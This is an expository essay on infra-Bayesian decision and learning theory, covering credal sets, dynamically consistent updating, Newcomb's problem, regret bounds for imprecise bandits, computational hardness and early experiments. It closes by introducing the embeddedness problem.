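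The odd bits may come from a computer larger than the agent, from an opponent, or from a process that no program can reproduce. The hypothesis is true in all these cases, and the agent can state it briefly and use it with little computation. A Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and it is false if those probabilities are wrong. Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) had already studied prediction with such sets, in a setting between the realizable one and one where the source of the data is completely arbitrary.

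A false hypothesis can still predict the even bits well. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which implies that a predictor using the Solomonoff prior eventually learns the even bits, whatever the odd bits are. It remained an open question whether the predictor also learns them when each even bit is random with a fixed bias, though Matolcsi guesses that it does. He complains that a model of ideal learning shouldn't need a difficult theorem to establish something any person would notice.

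For an agent that acts, the hypotheses are laws. A law assigns to each policy a credal set of possible histories. "The hot stove burns any hand that touches it" is a law that leaves the weather open. The agent has a prior over many laws, and its regret under a law Λ takes the same form as before, with worst-case values in place of expected ones:

regret(π, Λ, T) = max V(π′, Λ, T) − V(π, Λ, T),

where V(π, Λ, T) is the least expected reward that Murphy can impose on policy π while obeying Λ. If the world obeys Λ, the agent's expected reward is at least the best worst-case value minus its regret, even if none of its laws describes the world completely.

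Learning theorists already had a method for nonrealizable problems, called agnostic learning. An agnostic learner doesn't assume that any of its hypotheses is true and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. Appel and Kosoy note that this approach has a well-developed theory for learning from a fixed dataset and for predicting one item after another. There are far fewer results for reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions change what it sees next.

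An agnostic learner also has a different goal from an infra-Bayesian learner. Suppose the even bits are all 0, half of the odd bits are 1, and the hypotheses are coins with a fixed bias. The nearest hypothesis gives each bit a 1/4 chance of being 1. An agnostic learner that settles on this hypothesis meets its guarantee, although it never uses the rule about even bits. One could add the hypothesis that the odd bits are fair coin flips, but that may be false, and an agent that relies on it could lose to an opponent who controls those bits. An infra-Bayesian learner instead looks for a true but incomplete statement, such as the rule that the even bits are all 0.

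*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) combines the two ideas for learning from data whose source may change between training and use. It represents the possible sources with a credal set and derives error bounds both with and without assuming realizability.

A law can protect an agent even when the law leaves out much of the regularity in the world. Matolcsi considers a bit sequence with a 0 at every position divisible by a square larger than 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent incurs a loss of 1 for each 1 in the sequence and a further 0.1 for each foolish action, and that it acts foolishly for as long as it sees this sequence. One of the agent's laws requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and allows either bit at the other positions.

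Against an agent that never acts foolishly, Murphy does the most harm under this law by showing a 1 at every open position. That is two-thirds of all positions, so the average loss is 0.667 per step. Murphy could instead produce the sequence that triggers the blind spot. It has a 1 at only about 60.8 per cent of positions, but the foolish actions raise the average loss to 0.708. The blind spot therefore adds about 0.04 per step to the agent's worst case, and an agent with low regret under the law can't have it. If the foolish action added a loss of only 0.05, the average would be 0.658, so Murphy would have no reason to trigger the blind spot and low regret would no longer rule it out.

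### Updating without abandoning the plan

If an agent with a credal set updates by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, it can abandon a plan that it had good reason to choose. Appel and Kosoy show why with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The rewards follow one of two rules, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which.

- Under COPY, the agent gets 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
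- Under REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", because that helps under COPY and makes no difference under REVERSE HEADS. Before the flip, a plan to say "tails" in both cases is worth 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, while a plan to match the coin is worth 1 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. The agent should plan to say "tails" every time, because that plan has a worst case of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for matching the coin.

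Suppose the coin now lands heads. Both rules gave this a probability of 1/2, so the observation favours neither. Saying "heads" earns 1 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer sees a reason to keep to its plan.

The updated belief has lost the value that each rule would have given the agent if the coin had landed tails. With the agent's plan, this contributes 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. If the agent keeps these amounts, and multiplies the rewards after heads by the probability of heads, the comparison becomes:

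"tails": min(0.5 × 0 + 0.5, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25) = 0.5

"heads": min(0.5 × 1 + 0.5, 0.5 × 0 + 0.25) = 0.25.

These are the values from before the flip, and the agent says "tails" as planned. Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency.

The agent therefore has to store two things for each member of its set. One is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may differ from 1, so the total can record how probable the observation was. The other is a number giving the expected value on branches that did not happen. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of such pairs that meets some further technical conditions. A final rescaling ensures that a reward of 0 in every outcome has value 0 and a reward of 1 in every outcome has value 1. A credal set is essentially the special case in which every measure totals 1 and every extra number is 0.

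Much of this comes from the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In 1989 they gave axioms that imply maximin over a set of priors, and in 1993 they studied updates that account for what the decision-maker would have received if the observation had been different.

To stay consistent, the agent must let its updated beliefs depend on its plans and values. Suppose it had foolishly committed itself to say "heads" when the coin landed tails. That branch would then contribute 0 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. After seeing heads, the agent would value saying "heads" at 0.25 and saying "tails" at 0, the opposite of its earlier ranking. Two agents that start with the same credal set and see the same coin result can therefore need different updated beliefs, whereas a Bayesian's updated beliefs depend only on the prior and the observations.

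### Newcomb's problem

Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, described infra-Bayesianism in an earlier episode (2021) as a way to deal with both nonrealizability and environments that can simulate what the agent will do. The standard example of such an environment is Newcomb's problem. Omega offers the agent a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. Omega's predictions are always right, so an agent that takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000 and an agent that takes both gets $1,000.

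In reinforcement learning, an environment responds to the actions the agent has taken so far, but Omega responds to the agent's policy before the agent has acted. To express this as a law, Appel and Kosoy first write one ordinary environment for each possible prediction. The opaque box is full in the environment where Omega predicted one-boxing and empty in the one where Omega predicted two-boxing. The law includes both environments, and Murphy, who knows the agent's policy, chooses between them.

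This isn't enough, because Murphy may choose the environment with the wrong prediction. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a rule that sends the agent to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward, if its action contradicts the prediction. Murphy wants to keep the agent's reward low, so it always picks the environment in which the prediction is right.

| Rule | Agent takes | Box full | Box empty | Worst case |
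|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Nirvana | one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Without Nirvana | both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| With Nirvana | one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| With Nirvana | both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With Nirvana, the maximin agent takes one box. It never reaches Nirvana, and the infinite reward only removes the cases in which Omega is wrong. The infinite version requires deterministic policies, because a randomizing agent would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite in both environments. Appel and Kosoy also describe a version in which Nirvana gives a reward of 1 at every later step. This version covers fewer decision problems but fits better with learning theory.

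One critic called the argument a shell game, because outcomes are added by hand and given infinite value so that the minimum ignores them, when they could have been excluded at the start. Kosoy answered that a more general form of the theory doesn't need Nirvana, because the forbidden transitions can have probability zero and the total probability can fall below 1. In a later review of the sequence, Appel wrote that what had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work" now followed from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

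Kosoy's main answer was that a single Newcomb problem is the wrong test, because the usual decision theories assume the agent already knows how Omega works. She asks instead whether an agent that plays such a game repeatedly learns to do as well as possible. According to her, a classical reinforcement learner does in the original problem but not in every Newcomb-like game, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably does whenever the game is pseudocausal. Roughly, a game is pseudocausal if what the agent would do in some situation can affect the outcome only if that situation has a chance of arising.

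A version with two clear boxes shows why the condition matters. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone if it saw it full. Murphy can choose an environment in which Omega predicts that the agent would take both, and so leaves the large box empty. The agent never sees the large box full there, so it can't contradict the prediction and reach Nirvana. Its worst case is $1,000 whatever it would do if the large box were full, so maximin doesn't favor one-boxing.

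Adding a little noise fixes this failure. If the large box is occasionally full by mistake, a one-boxer sometimes contradicts the prediction, so Murphy has to avoid that environment. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the sequence of posts that includes Gelb's essay, works through both versions and several related problems. The critic expects a good learner to do better in the noiseless version, but Kosoy is inclined to accept the failure there, because a learning agent has to discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, and so can't also stick to a plan for that case.

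A Bayesian agent could also one-box by choosing a whole policy in advance and keeping to it, which is called updateless decision theory. Newcomb's problem alone is therefore weak evidence for credal sets. The stronger argument for them is that they let an agent update as it goes without abandoning its plan, and without a complete model of its environment.

### Pessimism and good luck

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many laws and learns which of them hold. Under maximin, it assumes the worst only about what the laws it has learned leave undetermined. For example, one law might cap a person's chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent that learns it can plan an ordinary day. An agent with one enormous credal set containing everything it couldn't exclude would be absurdly cautious, since something terrible could always happen in the next minute.

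This still lowers the average payoff when the environment is not adversarial. If the chance of heads in the coin example is actually 0.35, betting on tails earns 0.65 on average, while randomizing earns 0.5. An agent could learn a narrower law from many flips, but not from a single one.

Matolcsi describes a less obvious problem that occurs when things go unexpectedly well. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If no law it knows explains why Murphy would allow this good luck, low regret no longer requires the agent to keep its hand off the stove.

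Kosoy gives a small example of how this can happen. The agent loses 1 for each bad observation and 0.1 each time it takes action b, while good observations and action a carry no loss. It knows nothing about where the observations come from. Always playing a is optimal in the worst case, but so is playing b on the step after each good observation, because Murphy's best response to either policy is never to show a good observation, so the agent never plays b. In a less adversarial environment, the second policy may repeatedly lose 0.1 for no benefit.

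Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove in order to explore, just as early chemists did things that looked pointless to others. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already been burned many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't cancel what it had learned. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule out the behaviour, but expected a natural algorithm to touch the stove only if doing so made sense under some plausible hypothesis. She proposed a stricter requirement and then found a flaw in it. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit. This makes the behaviour easier to understand, but the regret bound still allows it.

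Matolcsi also considered laws that limit the average harm from everything the agent doesn't model, so that ordinary good luck wouldn't confuse it. A limit over a fixed number of steps fails in a world where good and bad runs keep getting longer. The agent couldn't test a limit over its whole lifetime until most of that lifetime had passed.

### Where the laws come from

The interval from 0.3 to 0.6 was an assumption, and a different interval would have given different values. If the agent allows every chance of heads from 0 to 1, a bet on either side is worth 0. An interval that is too narrow may exclude the truth, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. A critic can reasonably ask why any particular set is the right one.

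In a learning agent, the sets of probabilities come from laws, and the important choice is the prior over those laws. One could start with a simplicity prior that requires too much computation to use, then replace each hypothesis with a weaker, tractable law that it implies. The prior then gives less weight to regret under complicated laws, which take longer to learn. Anyone who objects to exact probabilities at this level can use a credal set of priors instead. *Credal Learning Theory* takes a more empirical approach and argues that one can infer the credal set from a sample of training sets.

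These methods reduce the arbitrariness but leave a choice of prior, which Bayesians also face. Matolcsi's more practical concern is that the laws have to be detailed enough to explain most of what goes well for the agent, yet simple enough to fit inside it, and nobody has described such a class of laws. Kosoy finds it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. She notes that a resource-limited version of the Solomonoff prior almost works, and that the simple algorithms of deep learning perform well across many domains. The success of deep learning is evidence that some such prior exists, but it doesn't identify which laws to include.

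### How much is new

Credal sets, maximin and much of the update rule predate infra-Bayesianism, and learning against an adversary is an established field. Kosoy accepts that treating every policy as a separate option in Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits whose rewards an adversary sets, gives a basic regret guarantee. She regards this as blind trial and error. An agent that faces 20 situations with two actions in each has more than a million deterministic policies to try, but an agent that learns a law can rule out most of them at once. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way for an agent that acts to treat partial laws as hypotheses, and an update rule that keeps its plans consistent. The theory's advantage over Exp3 depends on algorithms that exploit the laws.

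Matolcsi published a more critical review of the theory on the same day as his technical post, after studying it for three months as a research fellow. He found many definitions and conjectures but very few results that hold for infra-Bayesian agents and fail, or remain unproved, for AIXI. The theory doesn't address the problem of traps, and it hasn't produced a general prior that takes little compute to use. He advised newcomers to try their own approach to these questions before spending months on the formalism, but noted that only two people had worked on it for a few years and that the problems were hard. Defenders reply that results about bandits concern toy models but may be necessary steps towards stronger results.

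Matolcsi also doubted that studying idealized agents reveals much about real ones. He wrote that a better theory of rational choice would hardly have helped British generals predict Napoleon, and he expects the first dangerous AI systems to be just as far from any ideal. Kosoy guesses that studying the ideal will still give useful insight into systems that approximate it. Matolcsi was more favourable about the approach's treatment of nonrealizable environments, judging the guarantees weak so far but still an improvement on classical learning theory.

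## What has been proved and tested about learning with imprecise beliefs

When Matolcsi reviewed infra-Bayesianism in 2023, he found few theorems about how its agents learn. Kosoy and her collaborators have since proved several, mostly about bandits. In a bandit problem, the agent picks one option, or arm, at each step and sees an outcome that determines its reward. Bandit problems have no state that carries over between steps, so they contain no traps.

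### Between chance and an adversary

Learning theorists usually study two kinds of bandit. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, like the buttons of the coin machine. With K arms, the best algorithms keep regret to order √(KT), and no algorithm can improve on this in general. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can change at every step, even in response to the agent's earlier choices, so theorists use a more modest standard, the best single arm in hindsight.

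Bounds that grow with the number of arms are useless when there are infinitely many arms, so theorists assume some regularity. The simplest assumption is that each arm is a list of numbers and the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know. The weights are fixed and give the average reward in a stochastic linear bandit, but can change at each step in an adversarial linear bandit.

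*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a credal set instead. After the agent picks an arm, Murphy picks any distribution from that arm's set, and he can pick a different one each time. Each hypothesis is a law that assigns a credal set to every arm, and the agent must learn which law is true. Regret compares worst-case values, as it does for other laws.

In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a small city's traffic lights each day to minimize the time drivers spend at red lights. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of trips on the third road and the average total number of leisure trips are fixed but unknown. How residents divide their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights.

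A stochastic bandit can't represent this problem, because the split of traffic between the two destinations follows no fixed distribution. An adversarial linear bandit can't either, because the reward need not vary smoothly with the settings. For example, drivers may suddenly change their habits when a red light passes some threshold. Kosoy's model only requires the set of possible outcomes to vary regularly with the settings, but its standard for the algorithm is weaker. The algorithm learns to do as well as the best fixed setting would under the worst split of traffic, which may be well below what a good setting would achieve on ordinary days.

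### The algorithm and its bound

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, adapts a standard method for stochastic bandits that plays the arm with the highest plausible average reward. If the estimate is right, the agent does well, and if it is wrong, the agent learns something. IUCB works in cycles:

1. From the hypotheses it has not yet discarded, it picks the one with the highest worst-case value and plays the best arm for that hypothesis.
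2. It repeats this arm until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses.
3. It discards the hypotheses that fit the average badly and starts again.

The algorithm is thus optimistic about which law holds and pessimistic about whatever that law leaves open. If the outcomes keep fitting the optimistic hypothesis, the agent earns about as much as that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. The agent can earn this much without ever learning which hypothesis is true.

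The regret bound holds for what Kosoy calls linear imprecise bandits. Each hypothesis may restrict only the average outcome, and must do so through exact linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on the unknown parameters. The reward has to be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too steeply. Up to logarithmic factors, expected regret is then at most of order

(R/σ) · D² · W^(5/6) · √T + D² · C.

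Here D is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly how many numbers the agent has to learn. W is the number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes, and C is the range of the reward. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the algorithm only plays arms that are optimal for some hypothesis.

The other two parameters have no counterpart in the usual theory. The sine σ measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the space of outcomes. Suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis confines them to a horizontal line across it. A line at height 0.995 leaves Murphy a segment that reaches about 0.1 to either side, while a line at height 0.98 leaves one that reaches about 0.2. An error of 0.015 in the learned height therefore doubles the range of outcomes Murphy can choose from, whereas the same error near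 the centre of the disc would hardly change it. Lines near the edge of the disc meet its boundary at a small angle, so σ is small and the bound allows more regret.

R resembles a condition number, a measure of how much a calculation magnifies small errors. R is large when a slight change of arm or hypothesis can greatly change the predicted outcomes.

Kosoy proves that any bound of this general form has to grow at least in proportion to D, at least as fast as the cube root of R, and almost as fast as the square root of 1/σ. She leaves open whether it must also depend on W. The algorithm must be given T in advance. The bound is on average regret, so it doesn't rule out an occasional very bad run.

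The requirement of exact equations is the most restrictive. When an agent observes only coin flips, the possible average outcomes form a line segment, and an equation either picks out a single point on it or leaves it whole. The theorem therefore does not cover the belief that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. Kosoy shows that inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one family of examples, each hypothesis confines the average outcome to one side of some plane, and regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is now the dimension of the space that the plane divides. With D = 21, the exponent is 0.9, so the agent hardly learns. Many useful laws have this form, since people often know that a risk is below some level without knowing its exact value.

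When there is a clear gap between hypotheses that recommend different arms, IUCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of T. This applies to some repeated games in which a player doesn't know the payoffs and the opponent tries to minimize them. Exp3, the standard adversarial algorithm, guarantees only regret of order √T in such games. But Kosoy's bound also contains the factor (mn)^(17/3), where m and n are the numbers of options the two players have. That factor is about 2,600 when each player has two options and about 255,000 when each has three, so the advantage over Exp3 would take a very long time to appear.

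The bound is also loose in a case that theorists already understood. An ordinary stochastic linear bandit is an imprecise bandit in which the outcome is the reward itself and each hypothesis fixes its average. Kosoy's theorem gives regret of order D²√T for this case. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade had already shown that, up to logarithmic factors, regret of order D√T is achievable and no algorithm can do better. With 100 unknown weights, the general theorem's bound is therefore about 100 times larger than necessary.

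### How much a decision can reveal

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) remove this extra factor with a more general theory in which a model can assign any credal set to each action. The theory also covers episodic reinforcement learning, if one treats the choice of a policy for a whole episode as a single action.

Their starting point is the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for models that assign a single distribution to each action. An agent with an estimate of how the world responds can act to earn reward or to find out whether the estimate is wrong. The coefficient measures how much it must be prepared to lose when some other model is too close to the estimate for its actions to tell them apart. For an estimate M̄ and a tolerance ε, it is

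min over p of max over M of [best(M) − average reward of p under M],

where p is a distribution over actions. The maximum covers only the models M whose predictions, averaged over the actions in p, are within a squared distance ε² of the estimate's. The distance is the Hellinger distance, whose square for two distributions μ and ν is 1 − Σ√(μ(o)ν(o)), summed over the outcomes o.

Suppose the estimate for the coin machine is hypothesis A, under which the left button pays one time in five. If the agent always presses right, it can't distinguish A from B, and under B it loses 0.3 coins per press. The squared distance between the two hypotheses' predictions for the left button is 1 − 2√(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.2. If the agent presses left a fraction q of the time, the average squared distance is 0.2q, which exceeds ε² once q is above 5ε². B is then no longer a near match, and under A the agent loses an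 average of 0.3q coins per press. The coefficient for this estimate is therefore about 1.5ε². With ε = 0.1, the agent presses left slightly more than 5 per cent of the time and gives up about 0.015 coins per press.

Appel and Kosoy change the definition in three ways to allow sets of distributions. They first make the distance one-sided. Suppose a law allows the left button any chance of paying from 0.1 to 0.6, and the estimate is 0.2. Murphy could produce exactly the estimated behaviour without breaking the law, so the distance from the estimate to the law is zero, even though the law also allows very different behaviour. In general, the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ is

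max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

which is small when Ψ lies almost entirely inside Φ.

Second, they calculate the agent's reward from the estimate, because a law gives only a worst case and the true environment may give more reward. Third, they make the cutoff gradual, so a model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, at half weight. Without this change they could not bound the regret for models that are somewhat too far from the estimate.

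### From estimates to regret bounds

An algorithm called Estimations to Decisions uses the coefficient directly. At each step it obtains an estimate and draws an action from the distribution p that achieves the minimum. Appel and Kosoy prove that its regret is at most

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) is the new coefficient for the worst possible estimate, β bounds the total squared error of the estimates, α bounds the total amount by which they overstate the reward, and δ is the probability that those bounds fail.

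The term α is new. Accurate estimates can overstate the total reward by a lot when models are imprecise, but not when they are ordinary. Suppose the true law is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, its actual reward is 0.8, and the estimate is always 0.9. The estimate is always consistent with the law, but the agent overestimates the reward by 0.1 every time.

Appel and Kosoy produce the estimates with an artificial prediction market, an idea they take partly from work on uncertainty about mathematics. Each model controls a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept departing from a true model, its bettor would reliably profit and end up with more than all the money. That is impossible, so the odds must move close to what the true model allows. Another bettor always bets that the reward will be lower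 than predicted, which keeps the estimates from being too optimistic. For n models, β is at most ln(2n/δ), close to what Bayesian updating achieves with ordinary models, and α grows only with the square root of T.

The coefficient also gives a lower bound on regret, though it doesn't match the upper bound. If estimation errors are negligible and the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2). If it shrinks like the cube root of ε, the upper bound is of order T^(5/6) and the lower bound is of order T^(3/4). Despite this gap, the bounds help determine when an algorithm can keep regret below T^c for some fixed c < 1. No algorithm can if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. Estimations to Decisions can if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and good enough estimates are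 available.

For linear imprecise bandits with finitely many actions and outcomes, the new bound is of order D(1/σ + 1)R√(WT). Like the best bounds for ordinary linear bandits, it grows with D instead of D².

Appel and Kosoy also apply their results to robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. With S states, A actions, T episodes of H steps each and suitably limited rewards, they obtain regret of order H√(S³AT). The best previous bound was of order H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3), but one factor of H comes from a different scaling of rewards. With the same scaling, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. The improvement matters mainly because it shows that regret can grow as the square root of T.

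The maximin standard is important here because an earlier result shows that, in some of these problems, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Several laws in the agent's class may be true at once, and the bound holds for each of them. The agent's average reward therefore eventually comes close to the best guarantee that any of them gives, so the maximin standard doesn't confine it to the worst case of a single vague law.

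### Where the computation becomes too hard

The 2024 and 2025 bounds do not limit how much computing time the agent needs. Kosoy and Pathak address this in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). They call a learner efficient if it runs in time polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description, and if its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times T raised to a fixed power below 1. They require a fixed power because a learner that does exponentially long calculations could otherwise qualify by delaying them until T was large enough for their running time to be polynomial in T.

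There is an efficient learner for linear problems in which both the arms and the possible outcomes form balls. The learner maintains an ellipsoid that covers the combinations of arm and average outcome it treats as possible. It plays the arm whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best. If the observed average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

In the simpler version, the learner plays each arm for a block of n steps. Only about log n blocks can enlarge the ellipsoid, and each may add as much as n to the regret. Every other block adds about √n, and there are at most T/n blocks, so total regret is about n log n + T/√n. Blocks of length T^(2/3) bring this to order T^(2/3). A refined version replaces the ellipsoid's hard boundary with a penalty and ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current hypothesis is strong enough. This reduces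 regret to order √T, the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

Choosing the arm is the hard part, because the learner has to maximize a worst case, which is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard technique in optimization, to turn the inner minimization into a maximization. The result is a single quadratic problem with nine constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock had already shown how to solve such problems quickly to any precision when the number of constraints is fixed.

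Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the bound to √T after they gave it their notes.

Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard: the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the arms form a general polytope, or the equations may also depend linearly on the arm, so that they contain products of arm, hypothesis and outcome. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy once the hypothesis is known but learning is still hard.

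The simplex result is the most discouraging, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In one of Kosoy's 2024 examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines each month and observes which of three symptoms occur, one of which nobody can predict. That problem may still be manageable because it has only eight possible outcomes, and NP-hardness concerns how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem. But no efficient method will handle every problem of this kind as the number of outcomes grows, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

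### The search for a usable prior

These results bear on Matolcsi's question of whether a prior over laws can be both rich and tractable. The class of laws in Kosoy and Pathak's theorem is simple and tractable but far too narrow to describe a household or a city, let alone one that contains other agents.

Their hardness results imply that a larger class can be learned efficiently only if it has some structure that keeps planning easy, and their last example shows that easy planning isn't sufficient. They ask whether some set of oracles, imaginary devices that solve particular subproblems without using any computation time, would guarantee efficient learning. An answer would at least identify which subproblems a designer has to make easy.

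Researchers can also study partial hypotheses in pure prediction, without arms to choose. Kosoy and Pathak point to a framework by Alireza Pour, Farnam Mansouri and Shai Ben-David, and to Kosoy's related *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026). In that framework, a hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels for each item, and the learner must name one of them. For example, a film recommender may know that a viewer would enjoy any of several films without knowing which one they will choose. As in a robust bandit, the learner is compared with one that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will pick from the set. These problems are a natural place to look for tractable classes, but an agent that acts would still need a way to plan with them.

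### The first experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent built on these ideas. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting states. Its belief is an infradistribution, and it stores only the corners, which are enough to find a worst case.

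The first test compared the agent with an ordinary Bayesian one on four two-armed bandits. When the agent's belief contained a single measure, and so no Knightian uncertainty, it made exactly the same choices as the Bayesian agent and had the same regret.

In the second experiment, each arm's chance of giving a reward could change at every step. The agents knew only that it lay between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always played arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, this earns 0.3 less per step than playing arm 1 would, when arm 1's chance is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4. Always playing arm 1 can earn 0.5 less per step than playing arm 2, when the chances are 0.3 and 0.8.

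The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. Aryal and colleagues made each classical agent completely certain of one corner of the permitted range. One of the four corners favours arm 1, because there arm 1 yields 0.7 and arm 2 yields 0.4. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose arm 2. The experiment therefore shows that the infra-Bayesian agent can use the range without the prior that a Bayesian has to add, but it does not show that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

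They also tested a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box, $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor that is sometimes wrong. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box earns 10a on average and taking both earns 11 − 10a, so taking one box is better when a is above 0.55. The agent switched at that point and earned the best possible reward throughout. It had nothing to learn, because it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this tested its decision rule. Testing Kosoy's claim that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to do well in such games would take a different experiment.

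The fourth experiment did involve learning, because the agent had to find out which of two arms gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and which did so 30 per cent of the time. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70 per cent arm also had a small chance of causing a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was which, but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always played the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is relative to an agent that knows the true world.

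| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

A Bayesian agent that used posterior sampling did almost as badly with the wrong prior, with a median regret of 595.2.

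The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without estimating how common risky worlds were. But the Bayesian agent failed only because its prior was very poor. The reported regrets imply runs of 100 steps and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each play of the trapped arm, which is also the better-paying one. If a Bayesian agent gives risky worlds a probability r, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10r and the other at 0.3, so it prefers the other arm whenever r is above 4 per cent. A prior of one half would therefore have protected it as well as Knightian uncertainty protected the infra-Bayesian agent.

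In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. It worked out which arm had the higher reward but played the other one about 99 times in 100, for a median regret of 39.6. Choosing arms at random in a safe world would have given a regret of about 20. Because the agent rarely played the better arm, it could not learn that the arm was harmless. Aryal and colleagues report this drawback and note that their agent's regret remains linear, which means it keeps falling behind an agent that knows the true world at a steady rate.

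The theorems measure regret differently. In the second experiment, the agent loses up to 0.3 per step by the ordinary measure, but its maximin regret is zero because no policy can guarantee more than 0.4. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor contradict the regret bounds. They show that the update rule can be run on a computer and reduces to Bayes' rule when it should, and how much reward the agent loses through pessimism in a favorable environment. Because they use only two arms and a short list of hypotheses written by hand, they can't show whether an agent could learn useful laws about a complicated environment. Aryal and colleagues name larger hypothesis classes, continuous states and multi-step decisions as the next problems.

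## The observer's place in a physical hypothesis

The laws that an infra-Bayesian agent learns, like AIXI's hypotheses, describe what the agent will observe if it acts in certain ways. An agent that reasons like this is called Cartesian. It treats itself as separate from the world and connected to it only through actions and observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. A real AI, however, is a machine inside the world it is trying to predict. People built it, and they may modify it or switch it off.

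Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, without assuming a boundary between itself and that world. As far as Kosoy knows, the name comes from MIRI.

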